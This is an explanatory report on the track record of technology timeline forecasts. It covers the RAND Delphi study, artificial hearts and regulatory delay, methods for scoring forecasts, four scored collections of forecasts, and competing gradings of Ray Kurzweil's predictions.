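# How accurate past technology timeline forecasts were, how much regulation delayed new technologies, and what both imply for AI forecasts

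## What a technology timeline forecast claims and how it can be scored

A technology timeline forecast is a prediction of when a technology will exist or be in use. It may give a single date, a range of dates, or a probability that the technology arrives by a certain year. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the organised practice to the end of the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Since then forecasters have put dates on artificial organs, mind uploading, machines that build objects molecule by molecule, and human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Many of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can now be compared with events. The comparison is difficult because most forecasters didn't specify exactly what would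 have to happen by the date.

### Artificial organs by 1984

In 1963 and 1964, Gordon and Helmer, two forecasters working with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, sent four rounds of questionnaires to panels of experts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts receive a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons behind them between rounds, instead of debating face to face. Based on replies from 82 people, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) described a world in 1984 where implanting artificial organs made of plastic and electronics "will be common practice".

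If "organ" is read generously, this forecast was already coming true in 1964. The majority opinion sent back to the experts in the last round listed heart valves and electronic pacemakers as devices in use. If "organ" means a whole heart, the relevant date is 1982, when William DeVries of the University of Utah implanted the Jarvik-7 in Barney Clark, who lived 112 days. MD&DI's *Artificial Organs Produce Genuine Benefits* (1998) describes the Jarvik-7 as the first completely artificial heart.

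A technology can be demonstrated long before it becomes a product. The first artificial heart that a company could sell in the United States was SynCardia's CardioWest, as Meadows reported in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves drugs and medical devices. The FDA approved it in October 2004, but only for patients waiting in hospital for a donor heart. Artificial hearts are still not common practice. SynCardia (2024) wrote that none of the experimental hearts developed since then had reached widespread clinical use. The company has an interest in saying so, but news coverage also suggests that artificial hearts remain unusual. Gesund.at's *Drei Monate mit Titanherz überlebt* (2025) is a story about a single Australian patient who lived 100 days on an artificial heart until he received a donor heart.

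RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more favorable. It counts artificial organs among the predictions that came true because they keep people alive today. That is a fair assessment of the idea, but it doesn't address whether the predicted date was accurate.

### From idea to use

The trouble with the 1984 forecast is that a technology arrives several times over. Different people control each stage.

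| Stage | What completes it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Someone first shows that the technology works (the feasibility date) | Researchers, engineers and whoever pays them |
| Validation | Tests establish whether it works reliably and is safe | The developer, with the hospitals, volunteers or customers who take part |
| Approval | An official body permits sale or use | Regulators, under laws that legislatures write |
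| Diffusion | Use spreads through the population or economy | Buyers, professionals, insurers and suppliers |

The deployment date is when people outside the developer can lawfully and practically use the technology. It can differ between countries. SynCardia was distributing its artificial heart in Canada, France and Germany before the FDA approved it in the United States. Many technologies need no approval, and the developer of an ordinary computer program can release it and continue testing afterwards. Diffusion has no natural end point, since use typically grows slowly, then fast, then levels off. A forecast of "wide use" therefore needs to state what share of patients, households or firms will use the technology.

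Dates also depend on funding decisions, so a forecast is incomplete unless it states the funding it assumes. Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel for dates under both existing policy and a crash programme. For more than half of the weapon systems, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the remaining time by at least half.

### Mind uploading and molecular assemblers

Mind uploading is the popular name for whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In the usual proposal, technicians would cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them under electron microscopes, and trace every nerve cell and connection. Researchers would then add rules for how each kind of cell and connection responds to signals, and run the model on a computer. A human brain has roughly 86 billion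 nerve cells and something like a thousand times as many connections, so both the scanning and the computing are enormous jobs. People reading a headline can mistake partial results for an emulation. A wiring diagram lacks the rules needed to simulate a brain, and a simulation built from averages over many mice does not emulate any particular mouse. People also dispute whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, but forecasters don't need to settle this to predict when one will be built.

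A molecular assembler is a proposed molecular-scale machine that would build objects by placing reactive molecules at chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a flask collide at random and react where their properties allow. An assembler would follow a program, repeatedly pressing molecules against the exact spots where they should bond. In the ambitious version, assemblers would also build more assemblers. Living cells provide a partial precedent in the ribosome, which links amino acids in the order that a gene specifies but can make only protein chains. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea of assemblers famous in the 1980s, and "molecular nanotechnology" originally meant manufacturing with them. People have since used "nanotechnology" for much simpler things, such as fine powders and coatings, so a forecast of "nanotechnology by 2010" may be right or completely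 wrong depending on which meaning the judge picks.

### Methods of scoring

The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. That standard is sensible for a planner, but studies of past forecasts mostly score accuracy because nobody can observe what people would have decided without the forecast.

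The simplest way to score a forecast is to have someone judge whether it came true by the stated date. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving describes one study in which eight experts rated 100 forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (1) through "Not Yet" (3) to "What?" (5). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. So a forecast could pass with four ratings of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet", even though half the experts thought the event had not happened.

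Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong treats a miss of one year the same as a miss of fifty. The timing error, which is the date of the event minus the forecast date, measures the size of the miss. It is positive when the event came later than forecast. For the forecast of a whole artificial heart by 1984, the error is −2 years if the forecast meant a first implant, +20 if it meant a product approved in the United States, and at least +42 if it meant common practice. Events can also come much earlier than forecast. The RAND experts forecast a world population of about 8 billion in 2100, but Bauman noted that it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020, about 80 years early. A collection of forecasts needs two averages, one of the signed errors and one of their absolute values, because errors of +20 and −20 years cancel out in the signed average.

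A date alone also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. Gordon and Helmer charted "break-even" dates, which an event was equally likely to come before or after. If such dates are sound, about half of all events should happen later than forecast. But when Gordon and Helmer described the world of 1984, they left out the odds and simply stated what "will be". They had also asked experts for the year by which they were 90 percent confident an event would have happened, and this was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the break-even year. An event with even odds of happening by 1984, twenty years ahead, would therefore have a 90 percent chance of happening by about 2000.

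A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with numerical probabilities, which are scarce. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reported that long-range forecasting exercises often gave no degree of confidence, or used words such as "possibly" that mean different things to different people. Forecasts can also be perfectly calibrated without being informative, as when someone gives heads a 50 percent probability before every toss of a fair coin.

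The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures both calibration and how far a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average of the squares: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some authors add the squares for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score.) Suppose a forecaster in 2010 gives three technologies chances of 90, 60 and 20 percent of being on sale by 2020, and only the first makes it:

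- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The sum is 0.41, nearly all of it from the middle forecast. Dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25.

Squaring the differences gives a forecaster the best expected score only when she announces the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Her announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed the chance was 60 percent would get the best expected score by announcing 100 percent.

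A forecaster may get a good Brier score because the questions were easy. Muehlhauser gives the example of weather and sports forecasters, who may outscore people forecasting rare disasters without being more skilled. Comparing the forecaster's score with that of a simple method, such as extending the past trend, on the same questions addresses this problem, but he found that the old long-range forecasting exercises seldom allow such a comparison.

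### Vague wording, missing outcomes and famous examples

Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score by any of these methods. The RAND experts expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear enough to score without dispute.

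Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date even where change would be gradual. They reworded some questions between rounds to make them clearer. One, on machine intelligence, at first drew answers as late as "never". They changed it to ask about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the middle half of the answers then ran from 1985 to 2025. When they added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, the range narrowed to 1984–2000, though feedback between rounds may explain part of the narrowing. The clearer question also covers less of what machine intelligence could mean, since a machine could pass an IQ test and do little else.

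A less obvious error comes from leaving out forecasts whose outcome is still unknown, which makes forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2000 that five technologies would arrive in 2010, and they actually arrive in 2008, 2012, 2020, 2040 and 2060. Somebody who scores the forecasts in 2026 and counts only the technologies that exist will record errors of −2, +2 and +10 years, an average of 3.3 years late. The average for all five is 18 years late, but the two largest errors are missing because those technologies have not arrived yet. Forecasts with dates still ahead add to the bias, because a forecast for 2050 can be counted in 2026 only if the technology came early.

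The solution is to keep the missing cases in the sample and record what is known about them. In 2026, the last two technologies are each at least 16 years late, which is enough to establish that the median, the middle value of the five errors, is +10 years. It will still be +10 in 2060. Unlike an average, a median can be calculated even if one of the technologies never arrives.

Scoring only the forecasts that have come due is fairer, but it skews the sample toward short horizons. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected expert forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, no 25-year forecast had come due, and Muehlhauser notes that his "long-term" results rested mostly on horizons of three to five years.

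Famous cases can be picked to support either side of a debate about forecasting. The experts in the RAND study foresaw cheap oral contraceptives and a worldwide satellite communication system, but they also predicted a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and crewed flights past Mars. Measuring a hit rate requires choosing a source before looking at the outcomes and then scoring every forecast in it. People also tend to exaggerate famous misses when they retell them. Staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, traced many early AI predictions to their original sources and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known ones.

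### Regulatory delay and validation

Regulatory delay is the time that legal requirements add before deployment, beyond the validation a careful developer would do anyway. Counting all the time between a working device and an approved one would overstate this delay, as the artificial heart shows.

SynCardia says approval followed a ten-year trial. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2004) covers 95 patients, whose doctors found problems that bench tests had not revealed. The air lines that drove the artificial heart kinked when patients rolled over or sat on them, and some lines leaked until the company changed the design. Catheters obstructed a valve inside the device, which led to a new warning on the label. Thirteen patients had strokes. Much of the trial therefore counts as validation, because a careful developer would want to know all this before selling the heart,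 even if no law required it.

The official review was far shorter, at eighteen months. It ran from a filing on 11 April 2003 to 15 October 2004, according to the FDA's approval letter (2004). The company was responsible for some of that time, since it amended its application on eleven dates. BioWorld reported that approval also waited for a factory inspection, which a prudent hospital would have wanted too.

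However, a developer free of legal requirements might have run a smaller trial, or sold the heart to dying patients while still collecting data. In that case, part of the ten years was regulatory delay too. Counting only the review gives a delay of at most eighteen months, while adding the whole trial gives about eleven years. Both estimates use the same dates but rest on different assumptions about what SynCardia would have done if the law had let it choose, and the dates can't show which assumption is right.

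## Scored collections of technology forecasts

Most of the evidence on how accurate technology forecasts have been comes from four scored collections. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored the hundred innovations listed in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) looked for features that separate good forecasts from bad ones. Mullins, who had worked on that study, did similar work for Open Philanthropy on forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts of the equipment that armies would have in 2020.

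| Study | Forecasts scored | Judges | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight technologists and futurists | Average rating of 2 or lower on a five-point scale | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Analysts at a consultancy | Event close to the forecast date (within 30% of the forecast's length) | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
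| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 128 of them about technology | Analysts at the same consultancy | The same 30% rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | Ten US Army scientists | A tested system in any developed country, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |

The results run from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread comes from the scoring rules.

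### How the scoring rule changes the result

*The Year 2000* drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn, a nuclear strategist, had co-founded. Albright's panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation for days or months, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that the panelists differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

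The overall figure still seems fairly reliable. Andy Hines, who runs the University of Houston's graduate programme in foresight, graded the same hundred forecasts by himself and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close. He had read Albright's results first, so his grading wasn't blind, but he had hoped to find a higher number. He put the accuracy of his own and his colleagues' past forecasts at about 67 percent, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78 percent for his. Mullins judged 12 of 32 forecasts from the same book correct, or 38 percent, though that sample also included population and labour-force forecasts.

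Albright counted an innovation as timely if it arrived before 2000. Mullins and the Fye team instead allowed an event to come early or late by up to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passes if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast made in 1967 for 2000, the margin is about ten years either way, so a technology that arrived in 1980 would pass Albright's test but fail Mullins's.

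Counting partly correct forecasts can change the score even more. Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1970, asking them to look up to 30 years ahead. According to the Japanese research institute IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true if "partly realised" topics count. The figure falls to between 10 and 28 percent, depending on the survey, if only fully realised topics count. Neither figure is quite a hit rate, because the assessments came about 20 years after each survey, when some of the 30-year topics weren't yet due. The surveys still offer plenty of data for this kind of work, and researchers at HSE University in Moscow drew 647 observations from them on transport alone.

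Kott and Perconti's high score is also partly due to generous rules. A technology passed if someone had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, was offering it for sale, or was using it, even experimentally. It did not have to be in wide use, and arriving early counted as much as arriving on time. Kott and Perconti took the 81 statements from five works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Between four and ten judges rated each statement. When judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

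They also reported two higher figures, with about 81 percent of statements scoring at least half marks and 89 percent pointing to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still active. The second measure is too lenient to show much about timelines, since a forecast can pass it when the technology still doesn't exist. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and concluded that such forecasts can guide spending on long-range research, so they had some stake in a good result.

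### Kahn and Wiener's confidence

Kahn and Wiener's hit rate of 45 percent fell short of the confidence they expressed, though it would have been respectable had they claimed even odds. They called their hundred innovations "very likely" and wrote that for each one a responsible opinion could be found arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000. They added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates.

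Muehlhauser thinks this means Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. His evidence is the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 percent. If they thought everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the hundred a chance above 83 percent.

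On that reading they were grossly overconfident. If they gave every forecast a 90 percent chance and 45 percent came true, their Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent to everything. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

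Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but finds it less plausible. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that they agreed with the words "great likelihood", which could mean a probability as low as 65 percent. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. But assigning even 65 percent to every forecast gives a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than assigning 50 percent to each. They were therefore overconfident on either reading, though less so on the milder one.

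The other collections don't permit this calculation, because their rules score a forecast made with 60 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent. Mullins counted anything "likely" or "probable" as a forecast that the event would happen, and threw out statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps". Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasters' caveats, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". They also deleted the caveats of the defence analyst O'Hanlon, who had discussed his uncertainties at length.

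A fair target for the success rate is therefore below 100 percent, and the RAND experts' 90 percent dates suggest roughly where it lies. Those dates were typically 1.8 times as far ahead as their even-odds dates. If the experts' uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a perfectly calibrated panel would see only about half its events fall within 30 percent of the even-odds date. In Mullins's sample, about one in six RAND forecasts passed.

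### Methods and horizons

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, including its technology area, its country of origin and the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. Expert panels, however, produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. A 2012 extension for the US Defense Department checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that those using numerical trends and those with short horizons were more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

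At first sight Mullins's results support the case for trends. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48 percent of the time, computer models 38 percent, scenarios 30 percent and expert panels 16 percent. But Mullins worked from only 16 documents. (Open Philanthropy had picked 17, and one turned out to contain other people's forecasts.) The expert-panel figure comes from a single document, the RAND study. The quantitative figure comes from three, and they differ enormously:

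- NASA's *Outlook for Space*: 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded
- A United Nations study of urban population: 17 of 40
- A United Nations study of agriculture: 2 of 10

With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the subject. Forecasters extrapolate trends when the subject has one, but the RAND experts had to predict when things that didn't exist yet would arrive. Their low score doesn't show that they would have done better by extrapolating trends.

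Mullins's figures also cast doubt on the idea that experts are good at predicting whether a technology will arrive but bad at predicting when. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the main analysis (33 percent) had come true by any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends (67 percent). All 58 expert forecasts came from RAND, so this is weak evidence against expert panels in general.

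There is also reason to distrust the consensus that expert panels report. The designers of the Delphi method expected repeated rounds to draw experts towards agreement. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia, and found that in most cases opinions spread out further between the first and second rounds. The paper didn't test the accuracy of the experts' judgements, so it doesn't show that the panels' dates are wrong.

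The two teams' results seem to conflict on whether forecasts succeed less often at longer horizons. Kott and Perconti report that the success rate in the Fye sample fell from 38–39 percent at horizons up to 10 years to 14 percent at 11 years or more. Mullins found no decline, with success rates of 34 percent at 10 years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years, and 36 percent beyond 20 years.

Accuracy probably declined with distance in Mullins's sample too, but the 30 percent rule partly hides this by giving long forecasts an easier target. It allows a window of seven years for a ten-year forecast and nineteen years for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that if the event were equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, a random guess would succeed 12 percent of the time (7/59) for a ten-year forecast and 32 percent of the time (19/59) for a thirty-year one. The ten-year forecasts did almost three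 times as well as guessing, while the thirty-year forecasts had little room to do better than chance.

Mullins's statistical test doesn't support the conclusion that every method beat random guessing. Mullins tested whether each method did *worse* than guessing and, finding no evidence that it did, concluded that it did better. Expert forecasts succeeded only 17 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the random guess, averaged over all horizons. In the appendix, a version of the test on all 61 expert forecasts gives a p-value of 0.04, which would normally count as evidence that they did worse than guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find its random-guess model convincing, or the one in the Fye study.

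A better baseline would reflect how hard each question looked at the time. One forecast in Mullins's collection, that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000, was easy to get right. Kott and Perconti compare their score with the 72 percent that Parente and Anderson-Parente found for 18 thirty-year forecasts about mental health care. Half of those were forecasts that something would not happen, and 13 of the 18 were correct, which is not far above the nine expected from coin tosses.

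### Whether forecasters are usually too early

For *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser tracked down many old predictions and read histories of invention. His impression was that futurists have been far better than educated opinion at judging what is feasible, but often too optimistic about dates. He said that a systematic survey would be nice to have.

The surveys appear to contradict him. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. The average signed error was within a year and a half of zero for every method except expert panels, where it was −6.3 years, meaning that events came earlier on average than the experts had forecast.

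But these averages cover only events that happened, which in Mullins's main analysis means 236 of 423 forecasts. In the RAND panel, for example, the 19 forecasts with a measured timing error were too pessimistic by six years on average. The other 39 had no recorded date of fulfilment more than fifty years after the study, so the average leaves out the forecasts most likely to have been too optimistic.

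Counting the missing cases could easily make late arrivals outnumber early ones in the collection as a whole. If the 236 errors split evenly, with 118 early and 118 late, and a third of the other 187 forecasts concern events that may still come, late arrivals would outnumber early ones by about three to two. The true share of such forecasts is unknown because Mullins's sample includes many forecasts about economic growth and population, and a growth rate that didn't occur in the 1990s isn't "late" in the way that an artificial organ is.

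Some of the early arrivals are also suspect. Mullins set aside the twelve largest misses before the main analysis. Nine of these were events that came before the forecast date, and five of the nine had happened before anyone wrote the forecast. For example, the RAND study said that soldiers in 1984 would be using a lightweight rocket weapon, and the analysts matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942. They suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts. A simpler problem is that a description of the world in 1984 also covers technologies that arrived earlier. If one arrived in 1970, treating 1984 as its predicted arrival date turns a correct description into a fourteen-year error on the pessimistic side. Smaller mistakes like these may remain in the data.

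The samples also differ in how ambitious their forecasts are. Kott and Perconti note that the Fye team removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. Muehlhauser was thinking of futurists in general, including those who wrote about technologies that nobody has yet shown to be possible. A sample of shorter-term forecasts from published reports will contain fewer of the ambitious ideas that fail to arrive for decades.

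The two findings are compatible. When a forecast technology arrives, it is about as likely to be early as late. Across all forecasts, including those still unfulfilled, technologies are probably late more often than early. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's list had not arrived by 2000, but that list alone can't show that lateness is more common, because a forecast that something will happen "by 2000" can only be wrong by being late.

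None of the collections counts the technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most serious limitation, because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as much as expecting one that never arrives. Such omissions are errors of pessimism, so a fair test of whether people expect too much from technology would have to include them, but nobody has found a good way to count them.

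### Why computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication came true on time. In each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, transport, aerospace and defence, 50 percent or less did. The fields averaged only eleven forecasts each, so judging a couple of forecasts differently could change a field's percentage substantially.

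Other samples show the same gap. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. In Kott and Perconti's sample, 38 informational forecasts (about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems) averaged 0.87, and 43 physical ones (about weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. If half marks or better counts as a success, 36 of the informational forecasts succeeded and 30 of the physical ones did, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). Counting only scores above half marks weakens the result but doesn't remove it (p = 0.035). Three samples with different judges and rules agree, so the gap is probably real.

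Albright's explanation is that computing followed steady trends. By 1967, engineers could already see capabilities rising and costs falling each year. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, dates from 1965. Forecasters could extend these trends to estimate what would become affordable, but they had no similar trend to extend for human hibernation. Albright adds that falling costs let more people experiment, which helps keep the trend going.

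This is plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive. None of the four studies tested the idea by measuring how steady the trends were in each field before the forecasts were made and then checking whether steadier fields had better forecasts. Fye and colleagues wrote that their data did not explain the advantage, and Kott and Perconti called the reasons "far from obvious". Albright was more tentative in the version of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that Bell Labs posted, where he asked whether Moore's Law made the field more predictable. Mullins's documents contain a little evidence from outside computing, but it is mixed. NASA forecast well using quantitative trends, while the agricultural forecasters did badly with them.

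Computing forecasts may also have been easier to get right. "Pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify how many businesses, and companies were already buying computers in 1967. Forecasts of something already under way are usually more accurate than forecasts of something new, regardless of trends.

At least for military technology, delays in finding buyers, building factories or getting official permission can't fully explain why forecasts of physical technologies did worse than informational ones. Kott and Perconti's rules partly exclude these delays, because a tested system passed even if no army had bought it. The informational forecasts still did much better, so forecasters seem to have had more trouble predicting when physical systems would work.

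## Scored predictions of individual futurists

Large collections of forecasts average over many people, so they show little about how accurate any one forecaster is or whether forecasters grade themselves fairly. The best-documented individual forecaster is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Several people have graded his predictions, giving scores from 7 to 94 percent.

Kurzweil developed a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech recognition systems. He argues that the price and performance of information technologies improve exponentially, at a rate steady enough to predict, and calls this the law of accelerating returns. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

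### The gradings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil gave himself the highest score. In January 2010 he told a critic that 102 of the 108 predictions in the book were correct or would be within a few years, as the science journalist John Rennie recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October he counted 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 115 of them "entirely correct" (the 78 percent that Hines quoted), 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together give his well-known figure of 86 percent.

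Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions instead. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of their ratings, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, from a website where volunteers earned points for good works, rated 30 percent "true" or "weakly true" and 57 percent "false" or "weakly false". In 2020 Armstrong repeated this with 34 new volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. About 24 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and just over half were "false", not counting "weakly false".

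The lowest score comes from the software engineer Dan Luu, who in 2022 graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia. He found that 4 of the 59 he could judge (7 percent) had come true. He left out three more that a reader might count as successes, and including them would give 7 of 62 (11 percent).

| Grader | Predictions | Standard | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | His own reading, including events expected within a few years | 94% |
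| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | The same | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Ratings of "true" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | The same | 30% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | The same | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | Every part true as written, by the date | 7% |

### Why the scores differ

Luu's 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent are for different sets of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent claim and cited the Wikipedia list as evidence. Luu therefore graded that list, which also includes predictions for 2019 and some from an earlier book. His result shows that the list doesn't support the claim, but not how many of the 147 predictions Kurzweil misgraded.

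Armstrong's first group is a better check because it graded predictions from the same book for the same year. Its score was half of Kurzweil's, possibly because the graders differed in how they treated technologies that arrived late, how they divided the text into predictions, or how generously they read it.

Counting late arrivals as correct adds little to Kurzweil's score, which drops only to 78 percent without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. Mullins and the Fye team were at least as lenient, allowing a ten-year forecast to be off by three years. But they checked whether the event had happened, while Kurzweil was predicting that it soon would. For example, one of the 12 predictions said people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He thought the number would soon exceed a dozen,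 partly because he counted each processor core as a separate computer.

Kurzweil defended the rule with his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. If a computer first passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but he would still have been much closer to right than critics who thought it would take centuries. This is a reasonable defence of his general picture of the future, but it fits poorly with his view that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

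Dividing the text differently can also change the score. One sentence in the book says that people mainly use portable computers, which have become much lighter and thinner. Kurzweil counted this as two predictions, both correct. Armstrong's list also gave Kurzweil some easy points. It separated the claim that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, from the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. But splitting can hurt a forecaster when several statements depend on one that fails, because they all fail.

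Still, the difference between 147 and 172 predictions is too small to explain the gap. Even if all 25 extra predictions had failed, Kurzweil's 127 successes would be 74 percent of the total, so most of the gap must come from how the graders interpreted the predictions.

### One prediction under several rules

Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 "Cables are disappearing", and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would communicate by short-distance wireless. Graders have reached at least three verdicts on this:

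- Kurzweil marked it correct. He pointed to the growing use of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and noted that he hadn't said cables would already be gone.
- Armstrong marked it weakly true when he tried grading ten random predictions himself. His office was full of cables, but wireless components had become more common.
- Luu marked it false, because even in 2022 cables hadn't come close to disappearing. He was working from Wikipedia's shorter version, which says only that computer peripherals use wireless communication.

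The original wording also fails on a strict reading, because nearly every desktop monitor in 2009 had a cable. A later deadline would not change that, since most still have one. If a grader split the passage into six claims, one about the trend and one for each device, Kurzweil might get credit for the trend, the mice and the printers, for a score of three out of six.

A grader who reads a prediction generously should also check whether, on that reading, it was already true when the forecaster made it. Rennie identified this problem in another of Kurzweil's predictions. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that smartphones and other small devices would do much of their work, the prediction had arguably come true already, since such devices were then on sale. The generous reading of the prediction about cables has the same problem. Wireless mice had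 been on the market since the early 1990s, so if "disappearing" means only that wireless devices were spreading, the prediction described 1999 as well as it described 2009.

Armstrong didn't grade especially harshly. In his trial of ten predictions, he accepted anything that had happened by the end of 2011, and he found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. If 86 percent of the predictions had been true by his standards, a random ten would contain six or fewer true ones only about 4 percent of the time. So the gap between his assessment and Kurzweil's is probably not just due to which ten predictions were selected.

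### Predictions for 2019

Luu also objects that Armstrong's figures are shares of ratings, not of predictions. If half the volunteers rated every statement true and the other half rated every statement false, half the ratings would be "true", but the group would not agree that any prediction came true. Armstrong published the average rating of each statement about 2019 in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*. By Luu's count, only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true", while 32 round to "false". He concluded that the accuracy was perhaps 3 percent, and he called it nonsensical to pool the ratings and report 12 percent as plainly "true".

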